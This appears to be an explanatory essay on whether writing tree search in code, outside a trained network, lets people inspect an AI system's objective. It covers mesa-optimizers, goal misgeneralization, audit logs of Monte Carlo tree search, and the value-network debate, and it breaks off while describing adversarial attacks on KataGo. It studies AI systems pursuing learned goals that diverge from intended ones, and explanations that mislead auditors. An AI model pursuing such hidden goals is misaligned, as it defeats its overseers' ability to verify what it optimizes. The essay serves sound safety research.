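# Does external tree search make an AI system's objective inspectable when its evaluators are learned?

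## Why search was to be kept outside the network, and what "inspectable" means

A program that searches works through possible courses of action, predicts where each would lead, scores the results and picks the action with the best prospects. A chess program tries a move, then the replies to it, then the answers to those replies. It records the positions it has considered in a search tree, which branches out from the current position. The program rarely has time to follow a line of play to the end of the game, so it stops partway, at positions called leaves, and scores them with a component called an evaluator.

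For decades, people wrote the evaluators of chess programs by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the evaluator in the 2016 version of Stockfish, then the champion engine, as a weighted sum of features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. The paper's own program, AlphaZero, used a neural network instead. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights, which an automatic training procedure sets by repeated small corrections. A person who looks through the weights learns very little.

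Programmers therefore wrote AlphaZero's search, and anyone can read its code and log its steps, but training produced most of the scores that the search compares. Many later systems are divided in the same way, including programs that search over a language model's reasoning steps. Below, "external search" means a search procedure written as ordinary program code, outside any trained network. The question is how much of such a system's objective, meaning what it selects its actions to achieve, people can inspect when they can inspect its search.

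### How a network could come to search by itself

Interest in external search as a safety measure grew out of a worry that a network might learn to search inside its own weights. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the standard account of this worry. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible weights, and its criterion is called the base objective. The trained network usually applies learned heuristics and is not itself an optimizer. But training could also produce a network that does search, called a "mesa-optimizer", and the criterion it uses to choose among its options is the mesa-objective.

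Why would training land there? One reason is variety in the task, and Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of it. Suppose the environment presents N situations, each of which needs its own policy. Let P be the total optimization that training can apply, in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidates still in play. Building a search into the network that contributes x bits at run time costs f(x) bits of training. The other P − f(x) bits go into tuned habits, which training must spread over all N situations, while the built-in search brings its full x bits to whichever situation arises. Each situation then receives

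(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. With a thousand situations, a thousand bits of extra tuning buy one bit in each, so it pays to enlarge the internal search until one more bit of it costs a thousand bits of training. Compression pushes the same way. The list of turns through one long maze takes more space to store than a short procedure that solves any maze, and training tends to favour compact solutions. There are forces against it too. A limit on running time favours ready-made habits, and training that moves by small steps may never reach a search algorithm that starts to pay only when most of its pieces are in place.

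In 2019 this was largely conjecture. The clearest evidence since then comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network trained on the game with no planner and no explicit model of its environment. The researchers read future box pushes from its internal activations, watched it revise bad routes, and steered its behaviour by altering the plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces the mechanism in a network of the same design. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet. Erasing the contents of the 59 internal channels that carry the plan cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing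 the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers which act in an environment exist.

The evidence is thinner for language models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found that a model with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, represents the word "accountant" before it writes the article "an", and that this representation helps cause the model to choose "an". When models from the same family completed rhyming couplets, they often had a rhyme ready early but did not shape the line to lead up to it.

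### Goals that training cannot tell apart

A network that searches has a goal that nobody explicitly programmed. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze and 0 otherwise. Every door in training happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with a blue door and a red object that is not a door, the agent may go to the door or navigate just as skilfully to the red object.

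Training selects the weights θ whose policy π(θ) does best on the base objective. If the network is an ideal mesa-optimizer, it selects the policy that does best on its mesa-objective. Training therefore tests the mesa-objective only through the behaviour it produces, and cannot rule out any mesa-objective that yields good behaviour on the training data.

Experiments in actual mazes support this. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. When offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment in a simpler maze with more than 1,000 agents. In one batch they trained 100 agents identically except for the random seed, the number that fixes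 the starting weights and the sequence of training mazes. Faced with a green line and a yellow gem, many agents chose the line and others the gem. The likely cause is that yellow on a screen is red plus green, and each agent had learned to spot its target through one colour channel or the other. Neither experiment looked for a search inside the agents, so they show that goals can diverge in behaviour but don't identify the mechanism.

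*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the general condition, in which two goals produce the same behaviour during training but different behaviour elsewhere, goal-environment ambiguity. Better-chosen training situations narrow the ambiguity. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), concentrating training on the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score made goal misgeneralization rarer but did not eliminate it.

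The Sokoban network shows how much work it takes to find such a goal once it is in the weights. Its training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so one would expect it to assign lower values to longer paths. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values in its plan channels are unrelated to path length. The network still tends to take short paths, because a short path is the first to connect a box to a target. The discrepancy is harmless, but the researchers found it only after inspecting every channel by hand, and they still could not label 21 of the 96, even though the network was small and the game had only four kinds of object.

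### The 2019 proposal and its caveat

If the problem is a hidden optimizer that training has produced inside a network, one remedy is to supply the optimizer in code. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this twice. In section 2.2, on when mesa-optimizers arise, they suggest hard-coded optimization in which "the learned algorithm provides only the objective function and not the optimization algorithm". Their example is hard-coded Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of search AlphaZero uses. The stronger the hard-coded search, the less a network's performance would improve from learning its own.

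Putting a written search around a network does not prove that the network does no look-ahead of its own. External search may reduce the incentive for the network to learn look-ahead, but it need not eliminate it. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program modeled on AlphaZero, has an external search built around its network. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined that network by itself and found that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines of play.

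They return to the idea in section 3.3, which is about whether the mesa-objective will match the base objective. They argue that hard-coding may help here too, because it may let programmers specify or train the objective directly. A system could combine a powerful hard-coded search with a model trained to predict the base objective. Training would then reward that model for accurate predictions, even where an inaccurate prediction would happen to produce good behaviour.

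In another of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent that cares about pressing the button and an agent that cares about the light behave identically, so selection by behaviour cannot separate them. A model that must predict the reward itself can do better, because the training data record that the reward arrives with the light, ten seconds after the button is pressed.

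In the red-door maze the data contain no such clue, and the paper concedes that "a learned model of the base objective will still be underdetermined off-distribution", meaning in situations unlike the training data. It adds that hard-coding alone does not guarantee alignment. Suppose programmers write a flawless route-finder and train a separate network to predict which end points earn the reward. A network that scores doors and a network that scores red things make the same predictions on every training maze. If the route-finder is given the wrong network, the one that scores red things, it will search the new maze without error and lead the agent to the red object.

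The original proposal moved the optimizer into code but left the objective in the weights wherever the scorer is trained. The objective stays out of the weights only where people can write it down in full, as the rules of chess do for checkmate. Neither passage contains the further claim that people will be able to read a learned objective, and whether that claim holds depends on which parts of the system are code.

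### Which parts are written and which are learned

Five parts of a tree search system matter here. The search rule decides which branch to explore next and, at the end, which action to take. State transitions determine which state follows an action. A terminal test detects when the task is over, and rules may then determine the result. The evaluator scores states, steps or plans. The policy prior guides which actions the search considers first, and an action to which it gives almost no weight may never be scored.

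AlphaZero takes its transitions, legal moves and terminal results from the rules of the game. Its successor, MuZero, uses almost none of this. Inside the search, it replaces the rules with a latent dynamics model, a trained network that predicts the next state as a vector of numbers with no fixed meaning (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). Search programs built on language models vary more. In most of those that *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys, a state is the text of the reasoning so far. The evaluator may be a reward model (a network trained to score outputs), the language model judging its own work, or a written test such as running the program the model produced.

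| Part | AlphaZero | MuZero | Language-model search program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search rule | Written | Written | Written |
| State transitions | Written: the rules of the game | Learned: latent dynamics model | Usually written: code adds the new step to the text |
| Test for a terminal state | Written: the rules end the game and fix the result | None inside the tree: the network scores every state | Usually written for spotting a finished answer; rules fix the result only where an exact check exists |
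| Evaluator | Learned value network, except at terminal states | Learned value and reward predictions | Usually learned: a reward model or the language model itself; written where tests can run |
| Policy prior | Learned; the rules remove illegal moves | Learned; the rules remove illegal moves only at the root | Learned: the language model proposes the steps |

People usually mean the top row when they call these systems transparent. The objective is mostly in the evaluator's row, where the entries are largely learned, and partly in the terminal test when rules fix the result.

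### Three grades of access

An objective can be "inspectable" in several senses. For example, a teacher's standard for marking essays is *logged* if the school keeps a record of past marks. It is *queryable* if the teacher will mark any essay a parent submits, including one written to test a suspicion. It is *readable* if someone can state it well enough to predict which of two new essays will get the higher mark. Knowing the official marking scheme isn't enough for this, because the scheme may reward clear argument while the teacher's marks follow length. In that case, only someone who has noticed the effect of length can predict the rankings.

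Different claims about an AI system need different grades of inspectability. A log is enough for an auditor who wants to establish, after the fact, that the program took one route because it scored 0.8 and the alternative 0.6, but it doesn't explain those scores. A developer who wants to know before release how the system would treat a particular case needs a queryable evaluator. One query with a blue door would expose the red-door error, but only if somebody thought to try that color. Rare errors take many queries to find. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested 512 identically trained agents on 11 pairings of objects, with 1,000 mazes for each pairing, and found exactly one capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

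The strongest claim is that the system pursues the intended goal and will keep doing so in situations nobody has tried. Supporting that claim requires a readable objective, because no finite set of logged or queried scores determines the score of an unfamiliar case. People can test whether an objective is readable by writing down the criterion, having someone use it to rank cases that played no part in finding it, and comparing that ranking with the evaluator's.

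External search makes the lower two grades much easier to reach. An evaluator separate from the search has a defined input and output, so a programmer can record every score and, where a person can compose the inputs, submit new inputs. The Sokoban network had no separate evaluator, so its investigators had to work out which activations served as scores before they could record any. Whether an evaluator reaches the readable grade depends on what it learned in training, which the code around it does not affect.

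## What a search log records, and where its explanation stops

AlphaZero picks its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a search tree by running many simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position, follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a leaf, scores the leaf with AlphaZero's value network, and updates the record of every move along the way. Older versions of the method scored a leaf by playing semi-random games from it to the end. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move it played.

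### One move, step by step

**Selection.** At each position s, the program computes a number for every legal move a and follows the move with the highest. The formula, pUCT, appears in Schrittwieser and colleagues with the constants that AlphaZero used:

Q(s,a) + P(s,a) × [√ΣN / (1 + N(s,a))] × [c₁ + log((ΣN + c₂ + 1) / c₂)]

N(s,a) is the number of earlier simulations that took move a from position s, and ΣN is the total for all moves from s. Q(s,a) is the average score from those simulations, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. P(s,a) is the policy prior for the move. The constants c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652 set the weight of the prior against the average. Everything after the plus sign is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves with a high prior and shrinks as their visits increase.

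Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position with three legal moves. The first move has 77 visits, a mean of 0.60 and a prior of 0.6. The second has 23 visits, a mean of 0.50 and a prior of 0.399. The third has no visits and a prior of 0.001. The formula gives them scores of 0.697, 0.709 and 0.013, so the next simulation follows the second move, although its mean is lower than the first's. The third move has no mean yet, so the program uses 0, the value of a loss. Even after 800 simulations its bonus would be only 0.036, so it would stay unexplored unless the means of both other moves fell close to 0.

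**Expansion and scoring.** When the simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, AlphaZero's rules code produces the board and lists the legal moves. The network takes the board and returns a prior for each move and a single value for the position. The program adds the position to the tree and creates a record for each move, with N = 0, Q = 0 and the move's prior. If the position ends the game, the program uses the score from the rules instead of the network's value.

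**Backup.** The program then carries the leaf's score v back up the path. For each move, it replaces Q with (N × Q + v) / (N + 1) and adds one to N. If the second move above leads to a leaf worth 0.74, its mean rises from 0.50 to 0.51. In a two-player game, the program reverses the score at alternate levels because a good position for one side is bad for the other.

After the last simulation, the program chooses among the moves available in the current position. It plays each move with a probability proportional to N raised to the power 1/T, where N is the move's visit count and T is a setting called the temperature. At a low temperature, the program almost always plays the most visited move. Visit counts are more reliable than mean values because a move with few visits can have a high mean value by luck.

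The two criteria usually agree because pUCT sends more simulations to moves with high means, but they can differ. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe. The program chose a move with an estimated 54.04% chance of winning over a move whose estimate was 0.02% better but which had fewer visits.

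### What an auditor can read off the tree

Each move's visit count (N) shows an auditor whether the program examined the move and how closely. If the program gave a move few visits, the prior (P) and mean value (Q) show whether the network rated it low before the search or it scored badly when tried. The auditor can also follow the most visited move at each level to find the line of play the program expected.

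An auditor needs a fuller log than the finished tree to answer some questions. *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022) describes a program in the same family that stores several values for each position, including its prior, its visit count and the running total of the scores that have passed through it. The total doesn't record a leaf's own score separately. In a board game, an auditor can recover that score by subtracting the totals of the positions one move further on, adjusting the signs for whose turn it is, but logging each leaf score as it arrives is simpler. The totals also don't record the order of events, so an auditor can't tell from them when the program switched from one favourite to another. The pseudocode mixes random noise into the priors at the root, so replaying such a search exactly requires a record of the noise.

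### Two moves and six leaf scores

In a one-player puzzle with no element of chance, a program has run three simulations on each of two moves. The visit counts are equal, so it takes the move with the higher mean score. A value network scored five of the six leaves, and the sixth is a solved puzzle, which scores 1.00 under the rules.

| Move | First leaf | Second leaf | Third leaf | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
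| A | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.00 (rules) | 0.683 |
| A, with a second network | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.693 |

The program chooses B because B's scores add up to 2.05 and A's to 1.98. That is the complete reason, and the log records it. An auditor can also see that the program would have chosen A if any one of A's leaf scores had been more than 0.07 higher.

Suppose a second value network replaces the first and differs only in scoring A's first leaf 0.80. A's mean rises to 0.693 and the program chooses A, although the search code is unchanged. The new log explains this choice as completely as the old log explained the earlier one, but neither contains any reason to prefer one network to the other.

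A reader can work out arithmetically from the log why one move beat the other, but finding out why A's first leaf scored 0.70 requires probing the network itself. A longer search would average in scores from deeper positions, but most of those would come from the same network.

B's third leaf is different. It scored 1.00 because the puzzle is solved, and anyone who knows the rules can check that.

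### Counting the scores that came from rules

Since an auditor can check one kind of score against the rules and not the other, it makes sense to count them. The program labels each score with its source at the end of the simulation, and the auditor computes:

rule-scored share = simulations that ended in a state scored by the rules / all simulations

In the example, one in six simulations, or about 17%, ends at a finished game. The share is zero for A alone and one in three for B alone. It should count simulations, not distinct positions, because several simulations can end at the same finished game and each one enters the averages. In a chess opening where the tree contains no finished games, the share is zero and every comparison depends on the network's estimates. The share rises as the search begins to reach finished games.

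The share measures where the scores came from, not how much they affected the decision. Without its rule-scored leaf, B's mean would be 0.525 and A would win, so one score in six decided the move. Even when the share is high, the network still influences the decision, because the priors and earlier value estimates steer the search towards some endings and away from others. A finished game that the search never reaches contributes no score.

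Averaging can also hide a result that the rules have established. The puzzle's solver can play the winning line, so B is worth 1.00, but its mean is 0.683. Score-bounded search, one of the additions to Monte Carlo tree search that Kowalski and colleagues use, avoids this by also recording the worst and best results still possible for each move, given the finished games found so far. These bounds guarantee B a value of 1.00, which no network's estimate of A can exceed.

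One example comes from Breakthrough, a board game in which each player tries to get a piece to the far side. The chosen move had a mean score of only 0.46 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its bounds proved that it won in two turns. The two alternatives shown with it still had bounds of −1 and 1, so the search had proved nothing about them. With a log that separates proofs from estimates, an auditor has a complete explanation for the proved moves, down to the leaves of the search tree.

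### Explanations built from search trees

Few people can make sense of a tree with thousands of positions, however complete it is. In *Explainable Search*, Baier and Kaisers proposed research on programs that summarize such trees for their users. Their *Towards Explainable MCTS* (2020) describes an early prototype for Connect Four and Breakthrough. A user can ask why the program recommended or rejected a move, and can walk through the tree branch by branch. The answers compare how often the simulations reached events that players care about, such as the loss of a particular piece. The user can also run more simulations on a neglected move to see whether the recommendation changes. The paper leaves user studies to later work.

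An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, did test their explanations on people. Their planner assigns passengers to vehicles in an on-demand transit service. A dispatcher might ask whether a passenger will be picked up on time. The explainer turns the question into a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens along branching futures:

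AG(t_est ≤ t_p + t_a)

Here A means "on every branch" and G means "at every later state". The formula requires the estimated time to be no later than the requested pick-up time t_p plus an allowance t_a. Code checks each state in the tree against the formula, records the violations and fills in a written template. In one example, the answer about a drop-off is that the vehicle arrived late in about 10% of the roughly 150 futures the planner simulated, with delays of 19 to 27 minutes.

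The 82 participants rated these explanations as more understandable, satisfying and complete than either a map or a direct display of the search tree, and as more helpful in judging reliability. The planner's reward was a written formula, a weighted sum of the proportion of requests served and the timing of pick-ups and drop-offs, so there was no learned leaf score to explain.

A high usefulness rating is weak evidence that an explanation is accurate. In *Explainable Search*, Sironi, Wilbik and Winands (2023) showed 22 people several kinds of explanation for moves in SameGame, a puzzle that awards points for removing groups of coloured blocks. On a five-point scale of usefulness, explanations based on tree statistics averaged 2.47. Explanations that described features of the board, such as the size of its colour groups, averaged 3.79, although the search ranked moves by points and not by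 those features. The researchers also wrote one deceptive explanation, which gave bad reasons for the recommended move and good reasons for the rejected one. It scored 3.45, well above the explanations based on tree statistics. Most of the respondents were AI experts, though few knew the game well. The researchers suspect that the length and detail of the deceptive explanation distracted people from checking it.

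Recent systems use language models to make the questions and answers more flexible. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to sort each free-form question about a search result into one of 26 types and translate it into variables and logic. Ordinary code then collects the evidence from the tree, and a language model writes the answer. On 620 test questions about transit planning, an automatic measure of factual consistency rose from 26% for Llama 3.1 alone to 68% for the same model inside the framework. Letting code gather the evidence helped, but the answers still contain too many errors to rely on in an audit.

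In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) drop the formal logic and have a language model identify what the user is asking about and explain the choice from the recorded visits, values and risks. If the tree holds too little evidence about a move, the system runs more simulations from that point. The researchers tested it without users, on 21 questions about FrozenLake, a small grid world in which an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. In 15 cases, the explanation mentioned all the key evidence they looked for.

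An explanation can cite evidence from the search log and still get it wrong. The paper's sample explanation correctly gives moving left the best average value, −0.733 over 363 visits. But it gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in the next, and it omits the fourth direction. An auditor would have to go back to the log to find out which figure is correct. The design accepts values from either simulated play or a trained network, and both kinds enter the explanation as evidence with no account of where they came from.

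### When a network scores the leaves

In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied a program closer to AlphaZero. It plays Tug of War, a strategy game in which each side has two bases and buys troops to destroy either of the opponent's. It looks two decisions ahead, using trained networks to predict the next states and score the leaves. The states are readable lists of troops, buildings and base health. Five of the program's developers and designers spent about four hours looking for errors in its trees, mostly in games it had lost.

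The search trees contained several errors. In one tree, a damaged base regained health, which the rules forbid. A script written to look for the same error found it in four of six lost games, each time at the decision just before the loss. In another tree, the program's base had fallen to about zero health, so the game should have been over. The search instead continued to an impossible state, and the evaluator assigned that state a chance of winning. A written rule would have set the score at the end of the game, but the program never detected that the game had ended.

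The investigators came closest to explaining a leaf score when they compared two leaves. The program's evaluator estimates a separate probability for each way to win. Two nearly identical lines of play ended in nearly identical states, yet the evaluator predicted a win by destroying the top base in one and the bottom base in the other. The investigators could see that something was wrong with the evaluator, but not what in the two states had produced the different forecasts.

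Even finding such errors takes more than access to the tree. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) reports a controlled experiment with the same game in which all participants received a full explanation of the program's reasoning, including its search tree. One group also followed a structured review adapted from army debriefings, writing down what happened at each decision and why. Participants in that group were almost six times as likely as the others to find any particular bug.

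In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) automated part of the work by storing the trees in a database and letting users write rules that the program's predictions should obey. Some rules concern single states (no troops of a type without a building that produces them) and others concern transitions (no base regains health). Symmetry rules are the most useful for testing an evaluator. The two lanes of the Tug of War map are interchangeable, so swapping them should not change the chance of winning. The system swaps the lanes in every recorded state, runs the network again and lists the cases where the estimate changes.

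A symmetry test goes beyond the log because it submits new cases to the evaluator, and it doesn't require knowing the correct score. If the network scores a state 0.70 and its mirror image 0.50, at least one score is wrong. But an evaluator can pass every symmetry test and still give high scores to the wrong states, as long as it gives the same scores to their mirror images.

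## Is AlphaZero's value network its goal or an estimate of it?

A leaf score can be wrong only relative to some standard. In chess and Go, the rules provide one by defining every finished game as a win, a draw or a loss. If AlphaZero's value network estimates that result, then AlphaZero's goal is a few lines of readable code, and the network is a fallible aid to reaching it. But if the program in practice pursues whatever the network scores highly, most of the goal is in the network's weights.

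Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, and Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued about this question in the comments on Turner's post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). The argument stemmed from Turner's earlier essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, which claims that training a network with rewards does not generally produce a network that seeks reward. In a September 2023 note, Turner limited the essay's analysis to methods that adjust a network directly from its rewards, without planning. Branwen objected that AlphaZero does plan, and that capable future systems will too.

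### The two positions

Branwen argues that if a tree search runs for long enough, the tree grows to contain the whole game, the rules score every leaf, and the network's errors stop affecting the result. If the network overrates capturing pieces, a deeper search finds the lines in which the capture loses and lowers its value. On this view, the network is a cache, which stores earlier results so the program doesn't have to recompute them, and adding a cache to a function doesn't change what the function computes. The cached values also came from real wins and losses.

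Turner grants that a search optimizes reward if it scores its leaves by the reward itself, but denies that AlphaZero does this, because a learned evaluator scores most of its leaves. That evaluator was trained on wins and losses, but it could have learned to score highly anything that correlated with reward in past games. Turner would call a planning system reward-driven only if most of its optimization came from the direct search rather than the leaf evaluator, and points out that AlphaZero plays extremely well without search. KataGo, an open-source Go program built on AlphaZero's design, also plays well without search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that its network alone plays about as well as a top-100 European player.

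The two views coincide when a search reaches the end of every line of play, but they differ on whether a system's goal is what it would choose with unlimited search or what drives its choices at its actual search budget.

Later replies in the thread did not settle this. One commenter described programs like AlphaGo as a mixture, in which a part that directly maximizes reward relies on learned heuristics, and training then distils the search results back into those heuristics. In a later review of the post, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy accepted that deep learning often falls short of the reward-maximizing policy, but did not find this reassuring. She argued that a design that is unsafe when learning works perfectly is unlikely to become safe because learning falls short. Her argument is about how much to worry, and it leaves open which description fits AlphaZero.

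### What the convergence theorem guarantees

AlphaZero's selection formula gives Branwen's argument some informal support. A neglected move's exploration bonus grows roughly with the square root of the number of simulations through the position. The search therefore keeps returning to every move whose prior is above zero, and in a finite game it eventually plays out every line. Visits to an inferior move also grow only about as fast as that square root, so the move's share of the position's average value shrinks towards zero.

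Turning such a sketch into a proof is harder than it looks. The scores that reach a position depend on choices made lower in the tree, and those choices change as the search goes on. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, point out that the standard convergence proof, from 2006, assumed an independence that this feedback destroys. They prove a corrected version for a search of fixed depth H:

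|E[V̂ₙ(s)] − V*(s)| ≤ γᴴ × ε₀ + O(n^(η−1))

V*(s) is the true value of position s under best play, and V̂ₙ(s) is the search's estimate of it after n simulations. ε₀ is the evaluator's largest error on any position. The discount γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and η is a constant with ½ ≤ η < 1. When η is ½, the last term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

More simulations shrink only that last term. The evaluator's error is still multiplied by γᴴ, however long the search runs at that depth. With γ = 0.99 and a depth of 20, the multiplier is 0.82, so an evaluator that is off by as much as 0.5 could leave an error of up to 0.41, though the actual error may be much smaller. But chess and Go have no discount, and the multiplier approaches 1 as γ does. In such games, search removes the evaluator's error only by going deep enough to replace its estimates with the results of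 finished games.

The theorem also covers a narrower case than AlphaZero's. It assumes a single decision-maker, deterministic transitions, bounded rewards, and an exploration bonus similar but not identical to AlphaZero's. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) lists later work that extends the analysis to environments with random transitions.

Convergence can also be extremely slow. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) constructs a chain of choices on which an older form of Monte Carlo tree search does well in the limit but takes hyper-exponential time to get there. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) repairs the proof and extends it to AlphaZero's type of formula. In a chain of length 20, the player can stop immediately for a reward of 0.95, one step later for 0.90, and so on down to 0, while continuing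 to the end gives a reward of 1. Each step towards the end lowers the reward for stopping, so the search keeps turning back. With equal priors and an exploration constant of 4, the 2024 paper's formula gives at least 2²⁵⁶ simulations, about 10⁷⁷, before the search first reaches the end. Checking every path would take about a million steps. (The paper prints an even larger number of simulations, apparently because the calculation used the natural logarithm where the formula has base 2.)

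Orseau and Munos note that the bound fails for a search that never revisits a finished line. The bound also assumes priors that give no guidance. A trained network that favoured continuing would lead the search to the prize quickly, but that speed would come from what the network had learned.

### 800 simulations on a Go board

Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10¹⁷² possible states in Go. During training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations per move, which add at most 800 positions to the tree. An empty board has 361 points, so there are nearly 130,000 ways to play the first two moves. Ten million simulations would not cover the nearly 47 million ways to play the first three.

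For most of a game, the search only replaces the network's estimate of the present position with its estimates of later ones. This helps a lot when the later positions are easier to judge, as they are after a capture. But searching for the highest score also tends to pick out overestimates.

As a game nears its end, a larger share of simulations are scored by the rules of the game rather than by the value network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes the search used by Leela Chess Zero. Once a program like this finds a forced mate, simulations that follow it return exact scores, and the search increasingly visits the winning line even if the network had rated the position as lost.

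*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) reports on AlphaZero-style programs trained to play Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid, along with everything below and to the right of it, and the player left with the poisoned corner loses. Exact solvers can judge every move in both games. On 9×10 and 10×11 Chomp boards, the program's moves matched the solver's 61% and 47% of the time, and none of the 60 games on either board was free of mistakes. The program played consistently correctly only late in the game, when little of the board was left.

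The researchers then added a training signal that pushed the policy prior towards the solver's moves, without changing the search, the self-play procedure or the value targets. All 60 games on the 10×11 board were now perfect, as were 34 on the 9×10 board. Since the written goal and the search budget were also unchanged, the improvement came from what the network had learned. This fits Turner's claim that the network does much of the optimizing. It doesn't show that the weaker program had a different goal, since the stronger one pursued the same victory more competently.

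In Connect Four, the ordinary program matched the solver on 79% of moves and again played no perfect game. Part of that shortfall may be harmless, because the solver ranks quick wins above slow ones, while AlphaZero's reward is the same for both. But the program's sample game also swung between won, drawn and lost positions.

### How real results reach the network

The strongest reason to call the value network an estimate is the way it learns. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, give the quantity that AlphaZero's training minimizes:

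loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

Here v is the network's value for a position and z is the final result of the game in which that position occurred. The middle term pulls the network's priors p towards π, the probabilities that the search derived from its visit counts. The last term keeps the weights θ small. The program can't fill in z during play, so it waits until the game ends and then attaches the outcome to every position in the game, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) explains. The rules decide that outcome, so the first term penalizes the network if its values lose all connection to winning.

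The game result z is an imperfect check on v, though. It comes from a game that AlphaZero played against itself, so v approximates the outcome when both sides play as AlphaZero does, which may differ from the outcome under perfect play. If neither side ever finds the refutation of a bad position, that position will keep leading to good results. And z corrects v only at the positions that self-play visits.

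Grupen and colleagues measured the consequences in tic-tac-toe, where they could compare the network's value with the true value of every legal position. The program soon learned to play optimally, but in about 4% of positions its network confidently predicted a loss when the position was won, or the reverse. The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never visited. In some positions the policy output picked the winning move while the value output predicted defeat, which can happen because the training loss doesn't require the two outputs to agree.

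Search hid these faults because the game is so short that search soon reaches actual results. To find more of them in Connect Four, the researchers made the program play its least favoured move at every turn. Across 100,000 games, they found more than 50,000 endgame positions that the network misjudged badly. Their summary measure probably overstates the conflict between policy and value. It converts values into move probabilities with a formula that can make the best move at most about seven times as likely as the worst, so even perfect values would disagree with a confident policy. The misjudged positions don't depend on that measure.

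These errors also weaken the comparison with a cache. A cache returns only stored results, but the network also evaluates positions that no search has examined. Even when the search displays a behaviour throughout training, the network learns it incompletely. In an experiment reported in *When Search Teaches Style* (2025), researchers built a tactical hint into the search during training, then removed it. In 19×19 Go, the network alone then answered a forced threat 33.8% of the time, up from 0.6%. With the hint restored, the rate was nearly 100%. Because the hint was an addition to the search, the result bears only indirectly on Branwen's comparison.

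### Playing to win, and playing for points

Branwen also notes that these Go programs give up territory to make a win safer when they are ahead, and take large risks when they are behind. They do this because their tree search averages wins and losses and ignores margins. A program that valued territory for its own sake would not give it away. This behaviour is good evidence that winning guides the program's choices in ordinary games, but it doesn't show whether that guidance comes from the rules or the network, because a value network trained on wins and losses would favour the same moves.

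Programmers can write such preferences down. KataGo's search adds a term for the expected score margin to the term for winning, and its settings file gives the weight of each. In simplified form:

utility = w₁ × (chance of winning − chance of losing) + w₂ × f(score margin)

The function f flattens out, so extra points in a won game add little. Because w₂ is well below w₁, KataGo prioritizes a safe win and, among equally safe moves, picks the one that gains more points. Anyone can read w₁ and w₂ in the settings file and calculate how much winning chance KataGo would give up for a larger margin. But in midgame the winning chance and margin in the formula are network outputs, which can't be explained from the settings file.

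### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

In ordinary games, maximizing a good estimate of winning leads to the same moves as trying to win. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to find positions where the two lead to different moves. Their attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It had no access to KataGo's weights, but its tree search could query KataGo's network to predict replies. As the attacker improved, it faced later versions of KataGo and larger search budgets.

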